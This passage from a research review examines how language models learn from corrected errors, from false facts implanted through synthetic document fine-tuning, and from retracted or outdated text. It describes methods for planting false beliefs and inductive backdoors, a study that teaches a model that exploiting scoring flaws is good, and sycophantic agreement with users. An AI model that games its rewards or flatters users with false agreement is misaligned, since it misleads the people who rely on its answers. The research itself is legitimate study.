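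Final accuracy improved only modestly. On multiplication, the models trained with injected errors gained less than five percentage points over their twins. On Sudoku, Qwen and Llama gained about ten points, while Gemma gained nothing. Qwen's twin already solved 92% of the multiplication problems, which left little room for improvement, but Llama's twin solved only 2%.

A model could correct an injected error but miss the same error when it arose naturally because the program chose steps at random, whereas natural errors occur at steps that are hard for the model. If a model can add 9,872 and 86,380, the sum 106,252 will conflict with its own result. If its own calculation also gives 106,252, there is no conflict, and repeating the calculation will probably give the same answer.

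This doesn't explain the cases in which a model's output identified a mistake and then repeated it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may contain one mechanism for calculating a step and another for checking it, with no way for the result of the check to change the calculation. They did not test this by examining the models' activations.

### Better first answers or better corrections?

Training on corrected errors could make a model more accurate by teaching it to correct more of its own mistakes or to make fewer of them. The counts from the word problems are consistent with both explanations. The models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, which could be enough to account for the additional 10 to 14% of problems they solved at a retry rate of 0.2. But learning to tell ready quantities from unready ones should also improve a model's first choice.

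Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, separated the effect on first answers from the effect on later corrections in a related setting. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. The researchers cut such traces off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then fine-tuned two assistants on each version with the same number of tokens. Training on the longest version instead of the shortest raised final accuracy by about four percentage points, of which 3.75 came from more accurate first answers and 0.3 from later corrections.

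The traces in this experiment contained a lot of checking but not necessarily many mistakes, because Kang and colleagues kept only those in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. The experiment therefore shows that training on text with a lot of checking can improve a model's first attempts, but it's weaker evidence about text with real errors. In a separate analysis of eight existing reasoning models, the same researchers found that over 90% of rechecks confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

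Raczkowska and colleagues looked for direct signs of correction in their database model. The model was less confident about the words just before a cancelling token than about those just after it, which suggests that it uses the token to mark doubtful steps. This result doesn't show how much of the four-point gain came from those cancellations.

A pilot experiment in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) measured how well a model predicted corrections and how well it used them. A copy of the model that could see the solution wrote corrections to errors, and the researchers trained the model on the ones a verifier approved. The model became steadily better at predicting new corrections, but when it had to continue from an error by itself, it was less accurate than a model given the standard training. The pilot was small, and the original model already solved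 86 to 92% of the test questions, so the drop in accuracy may not be reliable. It still illustrates that a model can get better at predicting corrections without getting better at correcting errors itself.

### The same error in a user's message

Finished assistants often correct an error in a user's message but miss the identical error in their own. Tsui (2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench*. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. If the user's message gives the answer as 3, the model explains that the answer is 2. If Tsui inserts the 3 at the start of the model's own reply, the model stops there without correcting it.

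Tsui inserted errors into simple questions, school word problems and harder mathematics, and compared how often each model reached the right answer in the two conditions. The size of the blind spot is

$$B=1-\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in model's reply})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{error in user's message})}.$$

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message but only 15% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 assistants without reasoning training, while reasoning models had little or none.

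The assistants clearly had the knowledge to correct many of the errors, since they did so when the user seemed to have made them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui attributes the problem to post-training data. In typical sets of demonstrations for assistants, more than half of the examples contained no word that might introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". Two large sets of reasoning traces had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example.

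Fine-tuning an assistant with LoRA on only 5,306 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, but the assistant also improved on the mathematical tests. This suggests that it learned a general habit of correction from the traces rather than facts about the problems.

Tsui also found a direction in the activations of two models that separates an error in the user's message from the same error in the model's reply. Steering the models towards the user side generally made them correct more of the errors in their own replies, while steering in a random direction mostly did not. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along the direction Tsui found, so it must work in some other way.

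In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result by copying a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, from a model's own reasoning into a message labelled as coming from the user, a software tool or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped, so the effect did not come just from drawing attention to the claim.

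The relabelling had little effect on final answers. Even when the models didn't mention the false claim, they often worked out the right answer again without using it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to pick out a statement in their own reasoning and reject it. The researchers tested only 30 problems per combination, and chose problems on which the model had previously failed to correct the error.

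A model's failure to mention an error is poor evidence that it relies on the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that openly correct an inserted error, models that reach the right answer without mentioning it, and models that carry it through to a wrong answer. Models openly corrected the error in 27% of its tests.

Some ability to correct errors comes from ordinary pretraining. Ye and colleagues had suspected that web text contains few examples of correction, because writers usually delete their mistakes. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 OLMo-2 checkpoints, saved at different points in pretraining, on six sets of problems. They gave each checkpoint flawed solutions followed by "Wait,". In 231 of the 240 pairings of checkpoint and problem set, the model recovered from at least one planted error. It recovered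 from at least one of its own errors in 154.

A single recovery is an easy standard to meet, and the test of the models' own errors used only problems that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong, so the trends with pretraining are more informative. On school word problems, the logarithm of training compute had a correlation of 0.75 with how often models identified their own earlier solution as wrong, but only 0.26 with how often they then solved the problem. For planted errors, both correlations were 0.84.

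### Training stage, type of error and source

Ye and colleagues recommend putting corrected errors into pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They argue that a model can acquire the concept of a mistake from correct text alone, at least when the mistake is a step taken too early, but needs extensive training to act on it. Continued training also worked on a model that had already finished pretraining, provided that it changed all the parameters and used enough text, so the stage itself may not be the deciding factor.

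The training stage also can't explain the most striking result from fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues' method taught Qwen to correct 99% of injected multiplication errors, so fine-tuning was enough to teach it what to do after an error, but the skill didn't carry over to most natural errors. Tsui's brief LoRA training also succeeded, presumably because the assistant could already correct errors and had to learn only when to do so.

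The type of error explains more. To repair a false start in the word problems, a model only has to choose a different quantity. Ye and colleagues also suggest why it can detect this mistake just after making it. Before it names a quantity, it has to evaluate many candidates at once. Once it has written the name, it can focus on what that quantity depends on, and use information it had neglected to detect that an input is missing. Redoing a sum offers no such advantage, because the model has to repeat the calculation that failed. A model could therefore have a good concept of a missing input and still be unable to find a wrong digit.

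Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku partly to test whether easier checking would help, since checking a move against the rules takes less work than finding a good one. Two of the three models gained more accuracy on Sudoku than on multiplication, but Qwen's recognition of natural errors was far worse, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation.

The remaining question is whose error it is, which can mean either how the error is labeled or where it came from. Tsui and Chen and colleagues changed the label and kept the error the same. Wu and colleagues changed where the error came from but not its label, since both injected and natural errors appeared in the model's own solution. The label therefore can't explain why recognition fell from 94% to 8%.

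If the label is what keeps the model from finding its mistake, the model has the concept of a mistake and the knowledge to apply it, but has not learned to apply it to its own text. A single word or a few thousand examples can then make a large difference. If the source is the obstacle, the model may understand what a mistake is and still miss this one, because it checks the step with the same faulty calculation that produced it.

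Tsui's results suggest that the source matters more for the errors that models actually make. When Tsui presented errors that models had made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. The rest may have been beyond their knowledge. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and proposes that the errors a stronger model still makes are deeper and harder to fix.

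None of these studies found that corrected errors damaged a concept, except perhaps where the corrections were unreliable. But the corrections came immediately after the errors. In ordinary writing, an author may build on a false premise for many pages before someone refutes it, often in a different document. One could test the effect of this delay by having the solutions to the word problems use a wrong quantity for one, five or twenty lines before cancelling it. If the benefit disappears as the delay grows, BACK helps only while the model can still identify the step it cancels.

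## False facts taught as true

A model can learn to reject an error when the text corrects it, but much false writing contains no correction. One author states a claim confidently, and others repeat it and build on it. Researchers have deliberately taught models such claims. Their results suggest that a model comes to rely on a claim when many varied texts support it and little of what the model has already learned contradicts it. How authoritative the texts sound matters much less.

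### Teaching a claim with invented documents

Researchers usually teach a model a false claim through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many generated documents that treat the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, so their results are about fine-tuning rather than pretraining. For each claim, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence and consequences. A language model listed the kinds of document that world would contain, such as news articles and textbooks, then drafted and revised individual documents. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers added the same number of ordinary web pages and trained the assistant to predict the text.

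They also began each invented document with a short tag, which they masked. The model could then learn to connect the subject with the tag instead of bringing it up in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they put the claims in the assistant's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 prompts, or edited the parameters of a single layer to link a subject to a new answer.

The 24 false claims fell into four classes:

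| Class | Claims | Example | What the model had learned beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its cracks by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Events before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voted in 2022 to remove abortion protections from its constitution | Some reports of the real event |
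| Events after the training data ended | 5 | An uprising against Syria's President Assad failed in December 2024 | Nothing |

The assistants typically began giving the false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, though egregious claims required more. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how firmly the trained model held it.

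Signs of credibility made little difference. Models learned the claims equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that models learn faster from formal text when facts conflict, because Slocum and colleagues' invented documents all agreed with one another.

### Using a claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They measure it by generality (whether the model uses the claim in other tasks), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements). Generality and robustness are close to what this report means by endorsement.

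To test generality, the researchers gave a model trained on the false 450°F baking temperature three kinds of task: writing code for a smart oven, answering a question about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimating the bakeries' maintenance budget. The budget question never mentions temperature, but the answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Models trained on the documents used most of the false claims in all three kinds of task, although they used egregious ones less in practical tasks such as coding. Editing the parameters rarely had this effect.

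A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as one trained on varied documents, but used the claim much less in indirect questions. A model can learn to state a claim from repetition alone, but it seems to need varied examples to learn where the claim applies.

Models that had only read the claim in their prompt also did well on these tests, so applying a claim broadly doesn't show whether a model relies on it or is just going along with it. Whether the model keeps the claim when challenged does distinguish the two. When the researchers told the models that they had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim, while those with only a prompt often abandoned it.

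In another test, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The assistant trained on the Kansas claim conceded that a vote of 52% to 48% was narrow but kept reporting the wrong result. This was a fairly mild test, because the opponent attacked oddities in the story but never cited the real result.

Slocum and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the false claims and used four methods to make it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the methods consistently reduced its agreement with the claims, and it changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. One trace included the correct temperature for baking cakes, 350°F, but only as what people commonly recommend, and the model still chose 450°F.

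Documents in the prompt changed the models' answers more than arguments did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the trained models became much less likely to assert the false claim. But for most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the falsehood moved the original model about as far toward asserting it. The models were therefore following the search result, and had not necessarily recovered their earlier knowledge.

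Sutradhar and Roger combined training with prompting. They fine-tuned a model on 200 to 500 documents per claim, each preceded by the claim in a special part of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat whatever appeared there as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but the model still abandoned the claim when someone argued with it over several turns. Models trained in the usual way, on 10,000 documents about one claim, were more resistant to such arguments.

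The method may be less effective for claims about values. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach a Llama assistant that exploiting flaws in a task's scoring is compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find the flaws. Later training on such exploits still caused wider misbehaviour.

### The inverse-cube law

A false law tests concepts better than a false date does, because much more follows from it. If Kansas had voted the other way, some later political events would have been different, but the meaning of a vote would be the same. A false law of gravity would change how distance, force, orbits and the length of the year are related.

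The invented documents claimed that Newton had discovered the law $F=Gm_1m_2/r^3$, where $r$ is the distance between two bodies. The real law has $r^2$. For a planet on a circular orbit around a star of mass $M$, the false law gives

$$\frac{GM}{r^3}=\frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2},$$

so the orbital period $T$ is proportional to $r^2$ instead of $r^{3/2}$. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 2.3 Earth years, but it actually lasts 1.9. Circular orbits would also be unstable, and a small disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. A model that fully accepted the law would have to reject much of what it had learned about the solar system.

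If gravity followed an inverse cube law, either the Earth's year would have a different length or something else would keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions of each invented world partly to settle such questions.

The false law changed the trained model's answers to physics problems and its estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. But the model could still find the mistake when asked to criticise a text, as models trained on egregious claims generally could. Given full descriptions of the true world and the false one, these models rarely judged the false one more likely. Repeating an egregious claim in the instructions made a trained model less likely to agree with it, perhaps because the repetition drew attention to the claim.

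The model may have found the mistake more easily because the request to criticise the text attributed it to a different model with false beliefs. Attributing the text to another model instead of to the assistant itself sometimes made the falsehood easier to detect, much as relabelling an error did in Tsui's experiments. But the same wording did not help the model trained on the Kansas claim, which raised a confused objection about when an abortion ban took effect and then repeated the false result. The two cases probably differ because a model has learned many independent reasons from physics to reject an inverse cube law, but may have read only a few reports of the Kansas vote.

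The effect on estimates about distant planets is better evidence that the model kept its concept of gravity and reasoned from a false premise than that the concept was corrupted. A holist could cite the effect because a false claim about one subject changed the answers about another, but a model has to understand what gravity does to planets to work out what a different law would imply for them. A more direct test would be to tell both models to assume the inverse square law, then check whether the trained model can calculate with it as well as the original can.

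### Continued pretraining on false answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came closer to pretraining. They continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, by next-token prediction on text about 52 well-known facts. Each fact had one false alternative, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal. The texts imitated encyclopedias, news, forums and other sources. The models trained only on these texts at this stage, so the data was much narrower than a normal pretraining corpus.

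With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and with 90 or 100%, more than 55% of the time, reaching about 64% for the largest model. Typically, a quarter to a third of the answers were neither the correct one nor the false one, and this share changed little as the false text increased. The models were therefore replacing correct answers with false ones instead of becoming less certain. With 50% false text, they gave the correct answer only slightly more often than the false one, even though they had read about cheetahs in pretraining.

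The researchers also measured each model's preference between the correct answer $y^+$ and the false one $y^-$ to a question $x$:

$$\Delta LL=\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

A negative value means the model prefers the false answer. The preference tended to stay steady for a long time and then flip abruptly. When all the text was false, it shifted visibly after about 1,000 training steps.

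Churina and colleagues asked the models to justify their false answers. Early in training, a model that gave helium's atomic number as 4 explained that helium has four protons. Helium has two, but the model correctly used atomic number to mean the number of protons. The training had changed a conclusion, and the model adjusted a second claim to fit. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into repetition and fragments.

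Churina and colleagues conclude that the false text had rewritten the models' internal representations. The breakdown could instead come from training for so long on short texts about 52 facts. But a control model trained without false answers lost only a modest amount on a test of common sense, while the models trained on false text did far worse, so the falsehoods probably contributed. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved greatly at formal logic after training with 10% false text. It's hard to see why a few false facts would improve logic, which makes the other benchmark results less convincing.

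Some of the texts may have been true. Several texts meant to teach that hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck described street hockey, which people often play with a ball. A model could have learned from these texts to associate the question with street hockey.

Churina and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the change occurred. This method applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, to show which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. When at least half the text was false, the preference shifted mainly in the late layers, from about 25 to 36, though the layer varied by question. The false answer "okapi" overtook "zebra" at layer 9, while "tiger" did not overtake "cheetah" until layer 26.

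The researchers then copied activations from a clean model into a corrupted one, a method called activation patching. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in the late layers. That is only weak evidence that the damage is in the late layers, because a patch there replaces the outcome of almost all the earlier computation and would be expected to work well wherever the damage was.

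### How a network can learn to mark truth

Probing and steering rely on a network representing true and false statements differently. The training objective rewards only prediction, so it isn't obvious why a network would do this. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that when false statements tend to occur together, checking whether one statement is true can help a network predict the others. They also used a one-layer model to show how this check might work.

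Suppose the network reads a subject $x$ ("the capital of France") and a stated answer $y$, and has memorised the correct answer $g(x)$. Let $e$ stand for the vector of a subject and $u$ for the vector of an answer. The trained layer adds two contributions to the network's activations:

$$-\alpha_1e_x+\beta_1u_{g(x)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}-\beta_2u_y.$$

The first contribution comes from the subject and the second from the stated answer $y$, where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject to which $y$ correctly belongs. All four coefficients are positive. If $y$ is "Paris", the two contributions involve the same subject and answer with opposite signs, so they largely cancel. If $y$ is "Rome", nothing cancels. With every coefficient equal to one, the sum has length zero for the true statement and two for the false one.

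The network then rescales its activations to a fixed total length. After a true statement, little is left over from the first fact, so the prediction for the next fact takes up more of that length and the network becomes more confident in what it has memorised. After a false statement, the leftover vectors take up much of the length, which weakens the prediction. In this model, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones only after the rescaling.

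The network compares a stated answer only with the one it has memorised, so if training replaces the memorised answer, the marker should change too. Slocum and colleagues largely found this with ordinary truth probes, which they fitted on 200 statements about unrelated subjects. The probes classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except in the most egregious cases.

But the probes gave similar results for assistants that had only read the claims in their instructions. Lampinen and colleagues also saw the factuality direction flip during a conversation, without any training. A probe can therefore label a claim "true" because the model is treating it as true in the current context, even if the model would abandon the claim when challenged.

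Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among several. They found the same sequence, memorisation first and a truth marker later, in small transformers trained from scratch on real facts, one type of fact at a time. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds support from 14 small models. A single direction was worse than a full probe at separating true from false, and the gap was larger in models that could produce fewer of the facts, as we should expect if the marker depends on memorised answers.

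Whether models use such a direction depends on how general it is. In Llama 3 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues averaged the activations for true statements about which languages people speak, and separately for false ones. Steering from the false average towards the true one generally made the correct answer more probable, even when several false sentences preceded it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also found that steering along the direction for a particular domain helped. Steering along a direction shared by many domains made answers slightly worse, so a model can evidently have a general truth direction that doesn't control what it asserts.

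What a probe detects also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and that a truth direction that works for both kinds of sentence becomes dominant only in the middle layers. This helps explain why the probes that Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined did so badly on negated sentences.

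Pretraining does not steadily improve the marker, either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that tracks only what sounds true fails this test. As pretraining continued, the models repeatedly switched between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true. Whether a model marks a popular, confidently stated falsehood as false may therefore depend on when training stopped.

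### Correct answers in the early layers

Earlier research suggested that models may compute the right answer and then override it. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts with up to 40 examples of a classification task, all mislabelled according to a consistent rule. For example, every positive review might be labelled "negative". The experiment involved no training on false text.

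The pretrained model GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy across 14 tasks after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. When the researchers switched off the layers after the sixteenth, accuracy after wrong examples rose to 47.7%, while accuracy after correct examples fell only to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens, worked about as well. Some of these heads copied the false labels.

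Halawi and colleagues had conjectured that the model computes the right answer internally but outputs the wrong one to match its examples, but their results only partly support this. Stopping the computation early reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples from 28 points to 16, so wrong examples had already lowered accuracy substantially by the middle of the network. After wrong examples, stopping early raised accuracy by only about three points in GPT-2 XL and one point in GPT-NeoX.

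Later work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, has further weakened the idea that a model first settles on the correct answer and then overrides it. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a model that saw only a question developed a preference for the correct answer from about layers 16 to 19. When the prompt included a user's wrong opinion, the preference moved towards the user's answer at the same depth, and the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer.

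Models seem to accept false claims and corrections partly through the same mechanism. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that an intervention that reduced agreement with false claims also made models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

A model's knowledge can nevertheless remain separate from its deference to authority. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that the directions representing a source's authority were almost at right angles to the direction representing knowledge of the right answer. But in one medical case, a wrong hint still led a model to redefine a symptom that identifies a single disease, so that the wrong diagnosis seemed to fit. The false conclusion changed how the model applied a concept in that reply, although its parameters stayed the same.

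### When the answer changes but the marker does not

A model might repeat a false claim while its activations still distinguish the claim from true ones. Slocum and colleagues tested for this with "adversarial probes". They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, using invented documents. They then fitted probes to separate truth from falsehood across these subjects and 20 others that the documents did not cover, testing each probe on a subject left out of its fitting data. Including true claims made it harder for a probe to succeed just by recognising subjects from the invented documents.

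The probes missed the most plausible implanted falsehoods, which were all the events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before. Training had apparently made these claims indistinguishable from ordinary knowledge, at least with a linear probe.

When a probe succeeds, the model has kept some trace of the difference, which could help someone inspecting it. But that trace may not be a judgement that the claim is false. Slocum and colleagues broke one probe down into more interpretable features and found that it partly detected false statements and conspiracy theories, but also hypothetical scenarios and departures from the norm. The invented documents used words expressing surprise far more often than web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected that people described the claim as surprising, as they do many true claims.

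Even if a probe found a genuine marker of falsehood, that wouldn't show that the model's concepts are intact, so testing them requires checking the inferences the model draws. A model could mark "the heavier ball lands first" as false and still fail the problem about pushing an empty cart and a loaded one, like the physics students who had memorised the right sentence. The marker could also flip while the concept stays intact. The model that gave helium four protons still connected protons with atomic number correctly.

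The false answer can do harm even if the marker is intact, since an engineer given a trajectory based on the inverse cube law would still have the wrong trajectory. A more informative way to test whether a model is only pretending is to raise the stakes, and Slocum and colleagues did this by creating situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. An assistant told to pretend that a claim was true often stopped pretending. For subtle claims and events before the training data ended, an assistant trained on the documents was much more likely than the pretending one to keep giving the false answer.

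The training text can also determine whether a model endorses what it learns to say. In one version of the experiment, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and false. In another, the warning also listed the false parts. These warnings weakened only the egregious claims. The original model could easily tell that the documents were false when asked, but it learned the claims anyway.

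By contrast, when a model was trained on conversations in which the instructions told the assistant to pretend that the claim was true, it no longer asserted the claim once the researchers removed the instruction. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents had only part of this effect. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it usually answers. A warning tells the model that a text is false, but the text is still written in an ordinary, sincere voice. The instruction to pretend gives the model a different speaker to whom it can attribute the claim.

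## Retracted, superseded and contrarian writing

The false documents that Slocum and colleagues invented all agreed with one another. When a real claim is mistaken, someone usually withdraws, overturns or disputes it. How well a model can learn about this depends on the kind of text.

Journals retract articles that turn out to be unsound, for instance because the data are unreliable. The retraction notice is a separate document, so the article's text may give no sign of it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, points out that readers can also find a copy archived before the retraction, or a Wikipedia page that relies on the article. A training corpus may contain such copies and pages, so a model has to connect the article with a warning that appears elsewhere.

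Superseded work was reasonable when it was written, but later evidence overturned it, as with the phlogiston theory. Its vocabulary and style often show when it was written, and a large modern literature contradicts it. A model trained on both can learn what people used to believe.

Contrarian writing argues against a consensus and may be right. In 1984, Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported an alloy with a symmetry that crystallographers thought impossible. The Nobel laureate Linus Pauling replied in 1985 that the alloy was an ordinary crystal made of several intergrown parts. Shechtman was right, but a model trained on the literature of 1985 would have been trained on formal papers from both sides, and the established theory supported Pauling.

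### Do models know which articles journals have retracted?

Thelwall gave three openly available models, none with internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The articles had attracted unusual attention online, and the journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so the data probably included mentions of the retractions. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

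The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall also tested them on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Given only the title and abstract, they did so in about 0.06%. But these were ordinary articles, while the retracted ones were famous, so a model that simply associated controversial topics with retraction would produce a similar difference. Famous, disputed but sound articles would be a better comparison.

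The models also tended to recognise the same articles. All three identified 14 of the retracted articles, when about 0.5 would be expected if their answers were independent. All three missed 125, compared with an expected 98. Thelwall infers that the answers depended on information in the models' training data, which probably overlapped. The models' explanations were usually wrong, so they seem to have learned that some articles were in trouble without learning why. For a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, for example, Gemma mentioned fabricated data, but according to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

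These figures may understate what the models had learned. When the models answered that an article had not been retracted, they often gave the reason that its title and abstract didn't mention a retraction. They may have been searching the prompt for a retraction notice instead of using information from their training data.

The models can't have identified the retracted articles by finding mistakes in them, at least not by the standards they applied to ordinary articles. When Thelwall asked about "clear errors" in the ordinary articles, Gemma reported some in at least 97% of those from each journal.

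Some unsound papers do contain visible evidence of their errors. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) tested reasoning models on 245 preprints, mostly in mathematics and physics, whose authors had withdrawn them and named the error. Each model could list up to five problems per paper. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested in mid-2025, found the named error in about half the papers, but two other checks by models judged only 30% of the problems it listed to be real. The test excluded papers whose errors a reader couldn't find in the manuscript, such as bugs in code or unreliable raw data. A model could therefore learn to distrust a false proof from the proof itself, but it usually needs outside information to distrust fabricated measurements. Even with a false proof, o3 wrote about 3,000 tokens of reasoning per paper to look for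 the error, a step that ordinary pretraining doesn't include.

An earlier study, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether GPT-4o mini takes retractions into account without a reminder. The model assessed the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, most of them retracted, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction. The researchers also asked the model whether 61 claims from retracted articles were true, and it answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

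Neither study varied the training data, so neither shows what the retracted articles did to the models. A model not trained on an article might still accept its claim because the claim sounds plausible or because other papers support it. A retracted article can also contain true claims. A model may reject a false finding even if it can't identify the paper as retracted.

### Models trained only on old text

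A model trained only on text from before a certain date can't learn that later evidence overturned some of it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model pretrained on text from 1700 to 1913, mostly books.

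Both teams measured how unexpected their models found descriptions of historical events. If $L$ is a model's total loss on a description, in natural logarithms, and $n$ is the length of the description in bytes, the score is

$$\mathrm{BPB}=\frac{L}{n\ln 2},$$

the number of bits of surprise per byte of text. For both models, events after the cutoff had higher scores than earlier ones. A modern model that Luo and colleagues tested for comparison had a nearly flat score across the centuries.

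This confirms that the models have little information about later events, but not that their answers follow the science of their time. School science questions test that more directly. On the easier part of a multiple-choice test where guessing would score about 25%, talkie answered 56% correctly and TypewriterLM 43%. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model trained on web pages, scored 51%, and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 77%. Models can evidently learn a fair amount of still-correct science from old texts, but these models differ too much in size and training for the scores to show how the outdated parts affected them.

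Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well at language understanding and arithmetic. Bad transcription may account for much of the remaining gap. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

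A test's wording can also make a model seem to understand less than it does. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in older English. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66 to 54%. An experimenter who gives both models only modern questions could conclude that TypewriterLM lacks a concept when it is only unfamiliar with the language.

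Two smaller results are more directly about concepts. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about words that acquired new meanings during industrialisation, and found it could produce both the older and the newer senses. If Kuhn was right that scientific words change their meaning between theories, this suggests that one model can at least keep several meanings apart. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of computer programs, which did not exist in 1930, along with a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places. The model wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that it understands inverse functions. But the models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a one-character change is easy to make by chance.

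Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to periodicals that the library had dated by the year the series began. Post-training can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge talkie's answers in post-training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in modern-style lists after this training.

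*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that asking a modern model to write as someone from the past produces convincing results, even with the best models then available. So a model can associate old claims with old authors without necessarily reproducing how those authors wrote and reasoned. A small model that the researchers pretrained on books from 1880 to 1914 avoided later ideas but wrote less fluently.

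However, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an already trained assistant to give outdated names for bird species, and it then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century even in conversations unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as an important recent invention.

The bird names contained no information about telegraphs, so the model must have learned about telegraphs in pretraining. Fine-tuning seems to have changed which period it answered from by default. This fits the idea that a model uses the style and vocabulary of a text to infer who is speaking. It also shows that a model can start giving outdated answers about many subjects without losing its modern knowledge, and that narrow fine-tuning on superseded text may change a model's answers on subjects the text doesn't cover. The same text should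 have less influence on the model's default period when it is part of a broad pretraining corpus, which includes writing from many periods.

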